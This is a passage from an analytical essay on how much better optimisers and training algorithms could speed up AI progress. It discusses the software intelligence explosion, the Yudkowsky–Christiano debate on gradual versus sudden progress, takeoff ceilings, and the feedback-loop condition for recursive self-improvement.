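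A better optimiser probably doesn't explain most of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and models. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, which computes a network's gradients by passing errors backwards through its layers. But *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that the known biological alternatives are adaptations to slow, noisy cells with little long-range communication, and that they perform worse than backpropagation with Adam on large models. The brain may still use a learning rule that nobody has discovered, but the number of words a child needs to learn language doesn't prove that it does.

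The human example therefore bears only on the broadest of the three meanings of "near the frontier", that gradient-based learning as a whole is near the limit for any learner. It is good evidence that today's training is far from that limit in its use of text, but it doesn't show that gradient-based learning must remain far from it, because the fixed-data experiments made their gains with gradients.

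## What would the remaining gains mean for forecasts of AI progress?

If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, they could improve training methods much faster than anyone can build chip factories. For a while, nearly all further progress would then have to come from software, and that progress could last only as long as there were better algorithms left to find. This is the main reason forecasters argue about how much SGD and its successors can still improve.

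*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a world in which the amount of hardware stops growing once AI can fully automate AI research. It concludes that software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating, which it calls a "software intelligence explosion". One objection is that even very clever researchers need chips for experiments and training runs. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment or training run needs, so the same chips can do more of them. This reply also depends on how much algorithms can still improve. If they could improve only twofold in total, automated research could at most double what the existing chips can do.

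### One large step or many small ones

Forecasters also disagree about whether a large gain would arrive all at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated this in writing in late 2021.

Christiano relied on two generalisations, that giant jumps are rare when many people are making steady progress on a problem, and that problems worth a lot of money attract many people. Both apply to the cost of training. He thought halving training time was a normal result when Google's researchers spent a while on network design. He expected such gains to shrink eventually, though not by 2024.

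Yudkowsky thought that a decisive idea could come from a line of research that investors had neglected because it was not yet profitable. He compared this with human evolution, in which early intelligence was no help in outrunning a cheetah and became an obvious advantage only after a great deal of it had accumulated. He imagined a technique that trained very large networks about ten times faster, but then decided that the factor of ten was not essential. He thought an improvement that looked like only 20% could matter more if it made a new kind of learning possible, such as a system that keeps learning while in use.

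Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, a game-playing system that had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky at first thought that this might refute Christiano's view that progress is gradual. But MuZero had also reached higher scores, and an outside estimate put EfficientZero's real advantage at about 4× over a more data-efficient version of MuZero. Christiano guessed that the two previous advances had given gains of about 4× and 2×, so this one fitted the trend. DeepMind published similar results soon afterwards. Yudkowsky conceded the point but noted that even a world with occasional jumps looks gradual most of the time.

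One version of the argument for sudden progress concerns optimisers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes about n³ operations. If a mathematician found a practical method that took about n², inverting a matrix would also take far fewer operations, which might make true Newton steps feasible. One person could make such a breakthrough without gradual progress leading up to it. Sceptics accept that this is possible but see no reason to treat it as the default forecast.

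For a network with a billion parameters, the faster method would cut the number of operations needed to invert the Hessian from about 10²⁷ to about 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors. The lower figure is less than 1% of the arithmetic in a Chinchilla-optimal run. But the example is weaker than these figures suggest, because the Hessian would still be far too large to store, and the gain might be mostly in fewer training steps rather than less computation, as it was in the Gauss-Newton experiment.

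The history of optimisers since 2021 fits Christiano's view better. As Yudkowsky might have expected, Muon came out of a public contest instead of a large laboratory, but it improves training efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4 in careful tests. The transformer is a mixed case because it appeared suddenly in 2017, but its advantage over older networks grew gradually with compute.

This record is evidence against frequent jumps but only weak evidence against rare ones. If tenfold improvements in optimisers occurred at random once every five years on average, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none between 2015 and 2026. If they occurred once every thirty years, the chance would be 69%. Yudkowsky's later scenario is even harder to test this way, because the decisive innovation would appear on a benchmark as a 20% gain.

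### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Takeoff models are equations for estimating how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research. Their results depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly improvements become harder to find and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling might take 20% less time than the one before if the AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, or 20% more if they improve more slowly.

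| Ceiling on total improvement | Doublings | Time to reach it if doublings speed up | Time to reach it if doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32× | 5 | 20 months | 3.7 years |
| 1,000× | 10 | 27 months | 13 years |
| 10 trillion× | 43 | 30 months | Over 6,000 years |

If doublings speed up, raising the ceiling from 1,000× to 10 trillion× adds only three months, so the ceiling affects the size of the explosion much more than its length. If doublings slow down, nobody would get near the higher ceilings. This example leaves out that real progress would probably slow as it approached a ceiling.

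The last row uses the estimate in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which leaves human constraints aside. The paper argues that software could probably increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Effective compute is the amount of hardware that today's methods would need to achieve the same result. Forethought expects better chip technology to add about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, or about six if chips approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of computation.

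Forethought's estimate of thirteen orders of magnitude is far larger than any gain measured for an optimiser. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.4× speed-up is about 1% of it, and a 5.4× speed-up is about 6%. The estimate covers software of every kind, so it is closest to the any-learner limit. It is not evidence that a much better update rule exists, and it would hardly change if someone proved that no update rule could beat Muon.

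*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), uses an estimate of this kind in a simulation. In the discussion that followed, one of them explained that they had asked various people how software could become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. Some parts of the estimate cover specific improvements, which are easier to judge. Another part covers all other possible improvements, and they added it after a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental advances might exist. The same author called this part "especially ungrounded".

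Critics said that the simulation used too narrow a range for the distance to the limit. The reply accepted this and agreed that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But widening the range in both directions also makes small explosions more likely. The starting point is also uncertain, because estimates of the brain's lifetime computation differ widely.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

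Large potential gains in training efficiency matter only if AI research can achieve them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, examines whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. This loop is self-sustaining if it can accelerate progress without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

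The condition is that the product of three responses is greater than 1:

(algorithms' response to research) × (research's response to capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1

The paper puts the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, and the paper assumes that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds the same amount. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

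The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, a 10% improvement in algorithms makes research about 5.5% more productive, which leads to successively smaller improvements of about 5.5%, then about 3%, and so on.

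This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all training, and research inputs have still tripled, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already be self-sustaining at 9% per point. But the paper considers the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point, below either threshold. The paper calls its calculation very rough and adds that the effect of each extra point on research has probably been rising.

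Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief if AI improves only some parts of training. In the paper's example, two necessary processes each use half of the total compute, so cutting the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand only halves the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Automated research on update rules would stall in the same way if the optimiser is near its limit.

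METR has measured how quickly the returns to such research diminish on the nanoGPT speedrun. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Better models may reach a higher plateau, as Claude Fable 5's lead in Prime Intellect's comparison suggests.

### When better algorithms need more compute

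Many forecasts treat capability C as the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so doubling either has the same effect. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this, because the largest gains they found grew with compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with a formula for the extreme case mentioned earlier:

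C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, so capability cannot exceed T².

| Algorithms, A | Training compute, T | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, algorithms are ten times better than in the second, but capability doesn't rise because there is too little compute to use them. Once compute doubles, capability quadruples. Under this model, automating research with fixed hardware would produce excellent algorithms but only a limited rise in capability.

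Gains from better optimisers may depend less on scale than gains from better network designs. The advantages of AdamW and Muon look roughly constant across scales, so they would still apply in full if compute stopped growing. But these advantages are small, and the historical gains large enough to drive an intelligence explosion mostly depended on scale.

A laboratory with fixed hardware can still increase its training compute. According to an estimate cited in the paper, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A laboratory with a similar split could therefore make its largest run up to ten times bigger by stopping its experiments, but it could then no longer test new algorithms.

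The past bias towards large scale may also reflect what researchers were looking for. While compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to develop methods that helped in large runs. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do. The paper therefore leaves open rapid progress on fixed compute, but such progress would require research to change direction.

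### Speed-ups in months

We can express a one-off speed-up as the time that growth in compute would take to bring the same benefit. If training compute grows by a factor of G each year, a speed-up of s is worth

12 × ln(s)/ln(G) months

Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The last column of the table assumes much slower growth, which could happen if electricity or capital ran short.

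| Speed-up | Compute grows 5× a year | 4× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| 1.4× | 2.5 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| 2× | 5 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 5.4× | About 1 year | 15 months | 4 years |
| 1,000× | 4.3 years | 5 years | 17 years |

In these figures, every speed-up counts as a saving in compute. That is roughly right for the 1.4× measured for matrix-based optimisers, which save tokens with little extra arithmetic, but the 5.4× in the Gauss-Newton experiment was a saving in steps, not compute. A method would be worth the year shown in the table if it cut compute by 5.4×, which no known optimiser does.

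At recent growth rates in compute, the 1.4× gain from replacing AdamW with the best known optimiser would bring a forecast forward by less than three months. The uncertainty in most AI timelines is measured in years, so forecasters can largely ignore a gain of this size. A thousandfold gain would matter a great deal, but it would have to come from something very different from the optimisers tested so far. Small improvements in training would matter more if growth in compute slowed. At 1.5× a year, the same 1.4× gain would be worth four times as many months.

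A better scaling exponent would change the forecast differently from a one-off speed-up, because its benefit grows over time. If an optimiser raised the exponent of loss against compute by 5%, each year of growth in compute would produce about as much progress as 1.05 years do now. With compute growing 5× a year, the gain would match that of a one-off 1.4× speed-up after about four years and would keep growing.

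The conversion also gives the lead a company would gain by keeping an improvement secret. At recent growth rates, a company that alone had a 2× saving would be about five months ahead of rivals with equal hardware. The lead would disappear if they copied the method. A secret gain of 1,000× would put the company more than four years ahead, the kind of sudden advantage that Yudkowsky considered possible and Christiano thought very unlikely.
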